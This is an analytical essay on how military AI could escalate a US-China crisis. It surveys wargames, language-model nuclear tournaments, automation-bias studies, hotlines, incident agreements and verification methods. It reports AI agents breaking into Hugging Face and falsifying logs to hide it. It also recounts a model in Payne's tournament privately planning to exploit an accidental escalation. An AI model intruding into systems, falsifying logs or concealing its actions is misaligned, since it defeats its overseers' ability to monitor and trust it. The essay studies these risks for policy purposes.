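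The London raid also challenges the idea that differences between countries matter only through false beliefs. Churchill may have known that the raid, which was small, was an accident, and in July he had already asked about being ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September. The claim that intercepted messages had told Britain of Hitler's orders not to bomb London depends on one uncorroborated interview. But if Churchill did know the raid was an accident, better information about German rules would not have stopped him from bombing Berlin.

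In the worked example's terms, a military's beliefs about how to fight can lower the threshold for retaliation as well as change officials' estimate of whether the rival ordered the shot. Officials in Washington could therefore accept Beijing's explanation that its vessel had malfunctioned and still retaliate, if their commanders had persuaded them that letting China fire again was too risky.

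## What wargames and experiments show

Nobody knows how American or Chinese leaders would respond to a shot that no one had ordered, so researchers have tested parts of the escalation argument with wargames and experiments. In a wargame, players take the roles of officials and react to a crisis as it develops. Most games run only once, so researchers can't tell whether the same players would have acted differently under other rules. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups and change one feature of the crisis for one group.

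A single game can still influence policy. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked the players and helped turn US policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation. The players saw one way a war could become a catastrophe, but they could not judge from a single run how likely it was.

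### A game with machines on both sides

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the wargame most relevant to the escalation argument. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of autonomous systems.

According to an account of the game by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had many people on its ships and submarines because it had modernised slowly. The United States and Japan mostly left decisions to people and sent machines into danger. RAND considered the Chinese combination much more likely to lead to escalation. A machine can make an unexpected move before anyone intervenes, and if the enemy's reply kills people, there is more pressure to retaliate.

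The first moves had little effect. An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the AI system that advised Chinese commanders, but the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on it. During exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, the United States and Japan let their ships' missile defences operate fully on their own, and China only watched.

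China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. Nobody had died yet, but the United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing casualties, and the fleets withdrew. China declared victory, while the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

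The game gives some support to the third premise of the escalation argument, that an accident or a limited act can look like part of a planned attack. China may have thought it was taking little risk by destroying machines, but its opponents responded by killing a crew. RAND also reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, the turning points seem to have had less to do with speed than with confusion about the AI's purpose and the perception that attacking uncrewed systems carried little risk.

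The game is much weaker evidence that differing norms caused the escalation. The two sides differed in who made decisions and who was exposed to attack, and a single run cannot separate the effects of these differences. If both sides had left decisions to AI, they might have escalated even faster, which would suggest that the problem was permissive norms rather than differing ones. RAND calls the report exploratory, and the reported fighting stayed conventional.

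Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. China did not react to the autonomous missile defences, which suggests that a rival may miss or ignore such a signal. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

### Language models as national leaders

More recent studies replace some or all of the human players with large language models. In an early example, published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) lists early versions of ChatGPT and Claude and Meta's Llama-2 Chat among the models in Stanford's 2024 work. All are now several generations old.

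A second study from 2024, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues), compared 107 national security experts with language models that simulated players in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which an AI weapon misfired. The models and the experts agreed broadly but differed significantly in particular actions. According to Payne, the models were more aggressive and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

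The simulated players were also poor substitutes for individuals. When the models were asked to write discussions between players, the discussions were shallow and the players rarely disagreed. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their behavior. A model told to play a Chinese admiral could therefore give much the same answers as one told to play an American admiral.

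The models in these studies were not always more aggressive than people. For the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), researchers at George Mason University adapted a Stanford wargame about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. They ran it in December 2023 with two US National Security Councils, one led by people and the other by generative AI. The AI council was more cautious. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests the results depend heavily on the model, its instructions and the people it is up against.

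### The King's College London tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed of these studies. He had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play leaders of two invented nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

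In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
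|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The models never chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when they were losing.

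The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that took the more aggressive action in a turn generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough gain won the game. The models had the results of earlier turns, so they had a chance to learn that escalation tended to gain territory. Payne had also told them that one of the leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. In a real crisis, a president who used a nuclear weapon to gain an island might lose several cities, which no gain in territory would offset.

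GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it typically went no further than nuclear posturing and lost every game against the other two models. With one, it typically went beyond threatening a strategic strike and won 75 per cent of the time. This is relevant to the fourth premise, that a government is under more pressure to strike when it thinks waiting will leave it worse off. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines.

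#### Accidents and misjudgements

The tournament included the kind of accident that people fear from the uncrewed Chinese vessel. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The program told only the model responsible that this was an accident, so its opponent had to infer from the action whether it was intended.

Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Some of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice. There is at least one other error in the paper, as a footnote quotes turn 16 of Gemini's game against itself, but a table lists that game as lasting nine turns.

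The models could have used public statements to try to explain an accident, but some of their private reasoning treated the accident as useful. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably overestimated its willingness to take risks, and that it would use this reputation to keep the territory it had gained. A government might make the same calculation, and its rival would then be right to distrust its silence about an accident.

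A proper test of the third premise would compare how opponents responded to accidental and deliberate acts of the same severity. If the responses were the same, opponents could not tell the two apart. Payne has published his code and results, which should make this comparison possible.

The tournament also produced something like mirror-imaging, the second premise. Claude usually did what it announced when little was at stake, but at higher levels of violence it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its actions. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne calls that reading "pure projection", because GPT-5.2 was more restrained in those games and its reasoning left out the possibility that Claude might be exceeding its announcements on purpose. Before GPT-5.2's most extreme attacks, which came near a deadline, Gemini made the opposite mistake of relying on GPT-5.2's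 record of restraint in calmer moments.

The games between identical models suggest that similarity between players does not prevent nuclear escalation. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended after seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each player's readiness to escalate seems to have mattered more than any difference between the players. But this is weak evidence, because each model played itself only once and the two pairs played different scenarios.

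Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. Later work has not settled the matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries and called for controlled, repeated games to find the source of the escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models on a wider set of problems, including proliferation and arms control.

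*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, objects that abstract contests between models reveal little about how real wars escalate. The paper instead gives a model material on doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames, then asks it about American nuclear strategy in a war over Taiwan in 2030. This makes the scenario more realistic, but the answers will depend on the choice of documents. The paper presents the work as exploration, not prediction.

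### From simulated leader to adviser

In Payne's tournament, language models played heads of state, and nobody could overrule the actions they chose. A decision-support system might instead summarise overnight ship movements or draft five possible responses to a shot, and officials would discard some of its work. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

Some of the models' behavior in wargames could also appear when officers ask them for options. A model that never makes a concession when it plays a leader may also leave concessions out of a list of options. An officer who types that the president must decide within ten minutes may get more aggressive suggestions than one who leaves out the deadline. Researchers could test both by asking models for lists of options and changing one sentence of the request at a time.

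The tournament's rate of nuclear use cannot be applied to real crises, because the real rate depends on how often officials accept bad advice, which the tournament did not measure. Suppose a model wrongly recommends a strike in 20 of every 100 crises, and officials would never make that mistake by themselves. They will strike wrongly in five crises if they reject three-quarters of the wrong recommendations, and in 20 if they accept them all.

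Advisers might also use a model to predict what a rival will do. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which AI played the adversary. The AI tended to make a country behave very rationally, and in some circumstances it gave too little weight to leaders' psychology, regime interests and political volatility. An American staff using such a model in a Taiwan crisis might underestimate how far fear of looking weak at home could push Chinese leaders.

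### Automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The pattern partly resembles the shift from overconfidence to well-founded trust that Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

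The result matters for the first premise, that the two militaries differ in practice, because two navies with identical rules could still behave differently if one navy's officers had only a few hours' training with AI and approved almost everything the software suggested. However, the participants were ordinary adults with little at stake, and officers with more training and more to lose might respond differently.

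### Uncertainty about a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* comes closer to testing opacity. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played officials of an invented country, Green. Its ally had a maritime dispute with Purple, a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other was told only that they were unknown; the briefings were otherwise identical. The players did not know that Purple's moves followed a script and would become more violent whatever Green did.

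In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. Overall, players who knew about Purple's AI chose about equally forceful responses to those who did not. Those who knew picked the mildest kind of response ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Mid-level responses made up 36 per cent of choices among players who knew and 60 per cent among those who did not. CSIS interprets the mid-level responses as attempts to find out what Purple could do.

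A clearer difference appeared in the third round, after Purple had attacked Green's air bases, ports, intelligence satellites and early-warning radars with conventional weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited strikes. Those who did not know about it chose a stronger conventional response, and some argued that escalating now would prevent something worse later. The difference was statistically significant, but both groups stayed below the nuclear threshold and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. These results count against the idea that opacity about AI leads quickly to nuclear war.

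The result is suggestive, but it needs repeating. It was the only significant one among the six main comparisons CSIS reports. Even if knowledge of a rival's AI had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one significant result about 26 per cent of the time. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive player could have influenced many answers. The first-round percentages imply about 13 players in each group, which gives a total three short of the number who took part.

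The experiment also varied knowledge of capabilities, not of rules. An American official could know exactly how well a Chinese vessel identifies ships and still not know whether it is allowed to fire without approval. CSIS's finding would apply to the vessel only if uncertainty about its rules affects officials in the same way as uncertainty about its capabilities.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

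If an American ship sank the Chinese vessel after the shot, Beijing would have lost a machine but no sailors. In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran games with national security professionals in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Players responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone. This weakens the fourth premise for some incidents, because a government that has lost only a machine may find it easier to wait.

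If both sides expect little retaliation for destroying a drone, they may destroy more of them. In the RAND game, China's attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft eventually led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. RAND concluded that crewed systems may be better at deterring an attack. Uncrewed systems could therefore make a crisis more likely overall, even if both sides show restraint after the first loss.

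China's seizure of an American underwater drone in December 2016 ended peacefully, which fits Lin-Greenberg's finding. A Chinese naval vessel took the drone off the Philippines while the crew of the American survey ship *Bowditch* was trying to recover it. But the drone was unarmed and gathered oceanographic data, so Washington had little reason to use force anyway. A 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter also ended peacefully, even though both aircraft were crewed, the Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days.

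None of this evidence applies to the American reaction at the start of the destroyer example, because the victims were sailors, even though the vessel that fired was uncrewed.

### Americans playing Chinese commanders

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), Joshua Keating's report for Vox, describes a game that Stanford's Hoover Institution ran in Washington in autumn 2025. Keating and the other players, who included China specialists and political staff from both parties, took the roles of senior Chinese commanders. In the scenario, an AI-enabled defensive system misfired even though its settings kept a human in the loop, and a crisis over Taiwan began to escalate out of control.

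The scenario illustrates how a military can require human approval and still have an accident. But the designers scripted the misfire, so the game is not evidence of how often one would happen.

The choice of players is a deeper problem. When Americans guess what Chinese generals would do, they may assume that the generals think as Americans do. This mistake, called mirror-imaging, is what a test of the second premise needs to detect. Specialists on China should do better than other Americans, but measuring how much better would require comparing them with Chinese officers. CSIS also says that its games would ideally have included more players from outside the United States.

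### The experiment that would test divergence

None of these studies isolates the effect of a difference between the two sides' norms. The two sides in RAND's game had different norms, but the game had no comparison group. CSIS used a comparison group but varied players' knowledge of capabilities rather than their norms. Payne's models differed in many ways besides their willingness to delegate.

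A better experiment could use the destroyer example. Every participant would read about the same shot, with the same number of deaths and the same balance of forces. Half would learn that their own navy requires human approval for each shot, and half that it lets vessels fire without it. Within each half, some would learn that the rival's rules are strict, some that they are permissive, and the rest would learn nothing about them, making six groups. The figures below are invented and show the share of each group that would retaliate at once.

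| Participant's own rules | Told the rival is strict | Told the rival is permissive | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| Permissive | 60% | 40% | 40% |

To measure the effect of differing rules on their own, the researchers would look only at participants who knew the rival's rules. The average is (60 + 40) / 2 = 50 per cent in the two groups whose rules match the rival's, and (40 + 60) / 2 = 50 per cent in the two groups whose rules differ. With these figures, differing rules do no harm when everyone knows about them. If the second average were higher, differing rules would be dangerous even without misunderstanding.

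The last column is for testing mirror-imaging. Among participants who know nothing about the rival, 55 per cent retaliate when their own rules are strict, compared with 40 per cent when they are not. Participants' own rules make no difference when they know the rival's. The most likely explanation would be that participants who don't know the rival's rules assume they resemble their own. Researchers should also ask each participant how likely it is that someone ordered the shot. Otherwise, they could not tell participants who thought the shot was deliberate from those who thought it was an accident and retaliated anyway.

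Recruiting enough people would be difficult. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 55 and 40 per cent, the researchers would need about 170 people in each of the two groups that were told nothing. CSIS had 29 players in all, and Lamparth and colleagues had 107 experts. A survey of the public could easily reach that size, but its participants would lack the training that shapes how officers interpret a shot. The experiment would also need both Chinese and American participants, since they may respond differently to the same information.

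A survey of this kind would still not capture the effects of extra accidents under permissive rules or time pressure from faster systems, because every participant sees only one shot and has time to think. Testing these effects would require a repeated game with two live sides. Payne's program already creates accidents and hides them from the opponent, so a researcher could adapt it by making accidents more common for a side with permissive rules and varying what the other side knows. The results would describe language models, not officials, but they could help researchers choose which conditions to test on a few hundred officers.

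## Measures to limit the risk

Officials must choose safeguards before anyone has run an experiment of that kind. A safeguard can change what machines may do without human approval, what each side knows about the other's rules, or how long leaders have to ask what happened. In the worked example, strict rules made accidental shots much rarer. Officials who knew that the rival's rules were permissive were less sure that the rival had ordered a shot. Extra time did not change how sure they were, but it could still make waiting the better choice.

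### The dialogue and the incident channel

The present talks on AI began as part of a round of trade consultations in September, when the two sides held their first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the dialogue. After Xi Jinping's subsequent state visit to Washington, both governments announced further talks and a channel for reporting incidents, in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

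| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence," Donald Trump's preferred name for it, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use the term. The difference is probably harmless, because the White House means AI in general. Still, specialists normally use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, and an official who understood the term that way might not think the channel covered a drone boat's error.

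The next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). It is unclear whether it took place or what it covered. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. In Caixin, a Chinese business publication, Gilad Abiri (2026) similarly suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Both agendas are closer to regulating AI companies than to setting rules for warships.

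The channel also needs much more work before it can be used. Ten days before the talks were due, there was still no public information on who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff for this.

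Whether the channel matters in a military crisis will depend largely on the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Neither description clearly includes a shot from a naval vessel. The vessel's owner may also be the last to learn of the incident, and a report that passes from a company to a ministry and then to a foreign ministry could easily take more time than a destroyer's captain has.

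An officer with a question about the other navy's drone boat needs an answer from an officer in that navy, which the Treasury cannot provide. Linking the AI talks to trade has some advantages, since Bessent and He already talk regularly, but a new dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks too.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed weapons more directly. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would cover much more than the 2024 statement, which applied only to nuclear weapons.

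The evidence for this agreement is weaker, however. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. China's official news agency reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) recounts. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing prefers not to publish, or made a general remark by Xi sound more definite than it was.

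Even on Bessent's account, a single missile fired at a destroyer might not count as a "major military operation". If it did, Beijing could still say that a human had been involved because an admiral approved the firing vessel's patrol that morning. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole, and the American government has not answered. The understanding therefore leaves largely unsettled the rules that matter most in the first hours of a crisis, and it could mislead American officials as easily as the phrase "human control".

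### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang published more detailed proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* shortly before the September summit. The proposals come from an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

Sisson would give humans sole authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. This new rule would fill a gap on the American side, because Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber operations. A country that found an intruder in its nuclear command network could also conclude more firmly than it can now that either a person had decided to attack or the rule had been broken.

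The proposal works best if "start" is defined strictly. Suppose an American officer approves an attack on a Chinese port's computers, and the software then moves on its own into a military network that also carries nuclear orders. A human started the operation, but nobody chose that network as a target. Jiang's version handles this case better. It would set explicit red lines against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems or deciding to use nuclear weapons, and would also protect energy, finance and health care. Under his rule, the software would have to stop at the edge of the military network and request human approval.

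Software carrying out a cyber attack might not recognise where conventional systems end and nuclear ones begin, because some networks carry traffic for both and neither country is likely to give the other a map. Governments could partly avoid the problem by requiring human approval before an attack spreads beyond the network an officer named, whatever the software finds there. That would slow American and Chinese cyber operations, and commanders in both countries would probably object.

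Jiang's shared definition of "meaningful human control" would change what the two governments know about each other's practices more than the rules they follow. To be useful, it would have to be more concrete than the phrases they already use. For each kind of weapon, each government could state who gives approval, whether the approval covers one target or many, how long it lasts, and how many seconds a supervisor has to cancel an attack. Washington and Beijing could give different answers and still understand each other. Agreeing on a single standard would be harder and might produce another vague sentence, because governments with different practices can most easily sign the same text when it is vague.

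Sisson's earlier work with the Brookings-Tsinghua group proposed ranking the ways a military AI crisis could begin and the possible responses. A ranking would help the governments decide what to discuss first. A shared AI procedure can do little about an attack that a commander deliberately ordered. A software error that looks deliberate, the danger Xiao Qian stresses, is a better subject for cooperation because both sides would want to correct the misunderstanding. Sisson finds that there are no accepted estimates of likelihood, so any ranking would depend on judgement, and the two countries might rank the same incident differently.

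Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. If a military AI system did something unexpected, its government could call to say that this was a mistake, that nobody had approved it, or that officials were still finding out what happened. The last message may be the most useful, because it would let Beijing avoid both issuing a false denial and appearing guilty by staying silent.

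### How earlier hotlines worked

The two militaries have a poor record of communication. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the two defence ministries had no direct telephone line. The damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, and American diplomats complained that Chinese officials did not answer their calls in the first hours. The two countries settled the matter through a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. Choosing the words took much of the 11 days that China held the crew.

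The American and Chinese defence ministries set up a direct line in 2008, but this has not ensured that they talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talking. China had already suspended several regular military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

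Carla Freeman thinks a Chinese reply may take days, partly because a rigid hierarchy discourages junior officers from taking the initiative with Americans, according to The Straits Times. If she is right, adding a second hotline for AI incidents will not help unless the Chinese officer who answers has permission to speak.

These cases may make hotlines look worse than they are. By the time Austin called, the balloon was already in the sea and nobody expected another attack, so Chinese leaders lost little by refusing. They would have more reason to answer if they feared that American aircraft were about to bomb a missile base in response to an accident. But frightened leaders might also take longer to decide what to say. The two cases give good reason to doubt that China would answer within minutes, but much less reason to think it would stay silent for days in a crisis that could become a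 war.

Even when a call is answered, the caller has to believe what he hears. In the worked example, officials who assume that the rival follows strict rules think a shot is 100 times as likely to have been ordered as accidental. They would retaliate unless that ratio fell below about 2.3, so to hold back they would need evidence that was about 43 times as likely after an accident as after an order. A Chinese general saying "it was a malfunction" is much weaker evidence than that, since a general who had ordered an attack would say the same.

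A visible withdrawal can be stronger evidence of China's intentions than a verbal assurance. If Beijing ordered all its armed uncrewed vessels in the area to turn back and American radar confirmed it, China would be giving up an advantage that an attacker would want to keep. The withdrawal would also give the American fleet more time, because vessels 50 miles away could not follow the first shot with a second as quickly. A hotline would be most useful for arranging such a withdrawal, because China could tell the Americans what to look for and when.

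Contacts between the two militaries improved in 2026. Defence officials met in Washington for two days in early November to discuss crisis communications, and a working group on safety at sea met in Shanghai later that month (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). In September, General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, had met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific. If a destroyer were fired on, these officers would be much more directly involved than anyone at the Treasury. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two countries need a habit of talking before an AI crisis occurs. Familiarity might make a quick call more likely, though China has suspended such contacts before when relations worsened.

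### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their navies. The 1972 agreement required captains to stay clear of each other's formations, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. It did not limit the size of the fleets or their weapons. The two navies met every year to review complaints.

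The 1972 agreement dealt with behaviour that a captain on the other side could see, and a version for autonomous vessels could do the same. It might require an armed uncrewed vessel to keep five miles from any crewed warship, broadcast a signal that identifies it as uncrewed, and have a human controller answer radio calls within two minutes. An American captain could check compliance with each rule from the bridge without knowing anything about the vessel's software.

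Rules like these could change all three conditions. Fewer close encounters would mean fewer chances for an accidental shot. The captain would know from the signal that a machine might be responsible, and the distance would give him more time. However, a vessel that ignored the rules would look more threatening than it does now, which would be a useful warning if its owner meant to attack but dangerous if its software had failed.

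The two countries could build on their maritime safety talks, which date from 1998, and on the non-binding rules for encounters between ships and aircraft that they have had since 2014. They are also negotiating a memorandum on accident prevention, which China revealed after Xi's September visit. The Korea Times reports that progress has been slow because American officials disagree about it. It is unclear whether the memorandum would cover uncrewed vessels, but adding a paragraph on them would probably be easier than negotiating a separate treaty.

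The Soviet comparison has limits. American and Soviet ships mostly met on the open ocean, and both navies had global fleets that benefited from the same protections. China objects to American military operations near its coast, and some Chinese officials see safety rules as a way of making those operations more comfortable for the United States. China also claims Taiwan as its own territory, so any rule that applied in the Taiwan Strait would raise the question of who owns the waters. The 1972 agreement covered dangerous behaviour in peacetime, and neither side could expect it to hold once a war had started.

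### What each side could verify

A limit on a vessel's permission to fire would be hard to check because it concerns a software setting that nobody can see from outside, whereas satellites can check a limit on missiles fairly easily by counting silos. An inspector who read the vessel's code in port would still have to trust the owner not to load another version at sea. Neither navy would allow the inspection anyway, since an enemy could learn from the code how to deceive or disable the vessel.

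Even with complete access, an inspector could not tell from reading a machine-learning model how it would respond to an unfamiliar radar signal. The inspector could learn more by testing it.

The two navies could stage such tests without showing each other any code. Chinese observers might watch an American vessel go through 60 encounters resembling a crisis, with no one giving an order to fire. In the worked example, which uses invented figures, a vessel under permissive rules fires without an order in 5 per cent of encounters, so it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 60 without firing. A vessel under strict rules would have about a 94 per cent chance. A test with no shots fired would therefore be good evidence of how the vessel behaved that day. It would be little evidence of how the vessel would behave in a wartime setting, or of how other vessels would behave,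 since the navy giving the demonstration would choose which one to show.

Some physical controls are easier to demonstrate to another country. If a weapon cannot fire until an operator sends a code to a separate electronic lock, experts from the other country could examine the lock without learning how the vessel finds targets. The lock would have to be hard to bypass. It would also make the weapon useless when an enemy jams its communications, so a government is more likely to accept such a lock on a few sensitive weapons than across a whole fleet.

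Records made before a patrol could help after an incident. China could write a vessel's instructions in a short file and give the United States the file's hash, a string of characters computed from the file with a standard formula. The hash would not reveal the instructions, but changing a single word would produce a different hash. If the vessel fired, China could release the file and American technicians could check whether its hash matched. A match would show that nobody had written the instructions afterwards as an excuse.

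It would not show that the vessel had followed those instructions, or that no officer had sent a new order by radio. A separate recorder could store the messages the vessel received in a form that the vessel's own software could not alter. This precaution is reasonable, since VOA cites a report that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Even an intact recorder might be at the bottom of the sea, or held by a government that did not want to release its contents.

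None of these methods can verify a ban, but they could still be useful for agreements that do not depend on proof. Political scientist Erica Lonergan makes this distinction in an article on the September outcome, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). She treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to increase transparency and help rivals communicate. These measures cannot be enforced and do not change the balance of AI power, so it would be a mistake to judge them as arms control.

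### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Many American officials fear that any agreement on AI will slow the United States down while China ignores it. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and he has rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Lonergan's distinction partly answers this concern, because a telephone line, a signal on a boat and a shared list of definitions do not stop an American laboratory or shipyard from building anything. Bessent made a similar point about Shenzhen when he said human involvement in major operations had nothing to do with competition.

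The answer is less convincing for Sisson's rule on cyberattacks, which would restrict American forces and which nobody could fully verify. Defenders of the rule could reply that the United States has its own reasons to follow it. An American president would not want software to attack Chinese nuclear command by accident, whether or not China had made the same promise. Verification matters less if the rule is worth following even when China cheats. The argument fails if speed is decisive in cyber warfare, because requiring human approval would then put American forces at a real disadvantage.

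A second American worry is that China might use a hotline to gain time, by calling a deliberate shot an accident while it prepared the next one. This could happen, but an American admiral who takes the call does not have to believe the claim or stop preparing his defences. He could ask China to withdraw other vessels and watch whether it did.

Chinese officials have a different reason for caution: openness is riskier for the weaker side. A country with a small nuclear arsenal depends partly on hiding it, and admitting that a system is unreliable could invite an attack. The United States also asks for cooperation on AI while restricting China's access to advanced chips. A China Daily editorial (2026) calls this a contradiction between American words and actions, and Beijing has long argued that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. On this view, American requests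 for transparency look like another way to learn how far behind China is.

This suspicion is partly justified, because a rival that knew exactly when a Chinese vessel could fire would also know how to approach it safely. But China could disclose that a class of vessel may fire without fresh approval and still keep the conditions secret. It would not have to reveal missile locations, sensor quality or test results. China could also insist that each side disclose the same facts at the same time. A weaker country, too, has a lot to lose from a war that starts by mistake.

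The two governments also assign responsibility for AI differently. The Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department handles it alongside nuclear weapons, while American responsibility is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. China wants the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI, but in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), its foreign ministry spokesman also welcomed talks with Washington. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. The later claim about Shenzhen suggests that slightly more is possible than he expected, if both governments put it in writing.

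### What either government could do alone

The United States and China could each take some of the most useful steps without an agreement between them. The Pentagon could publish whatever has replaced or will replace the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and state which uncrewed vessels may defend themselves without approval. It could also require a senior review for those vessels, which the 2023 text exempts. China could publish a short equivalent specifying who may authorise an autonomous weapon. Either government would have to keep its published rules up to date in a crisis, because a rival that trusted an old promise of strict control would be more likely to treat an accident as an attack.

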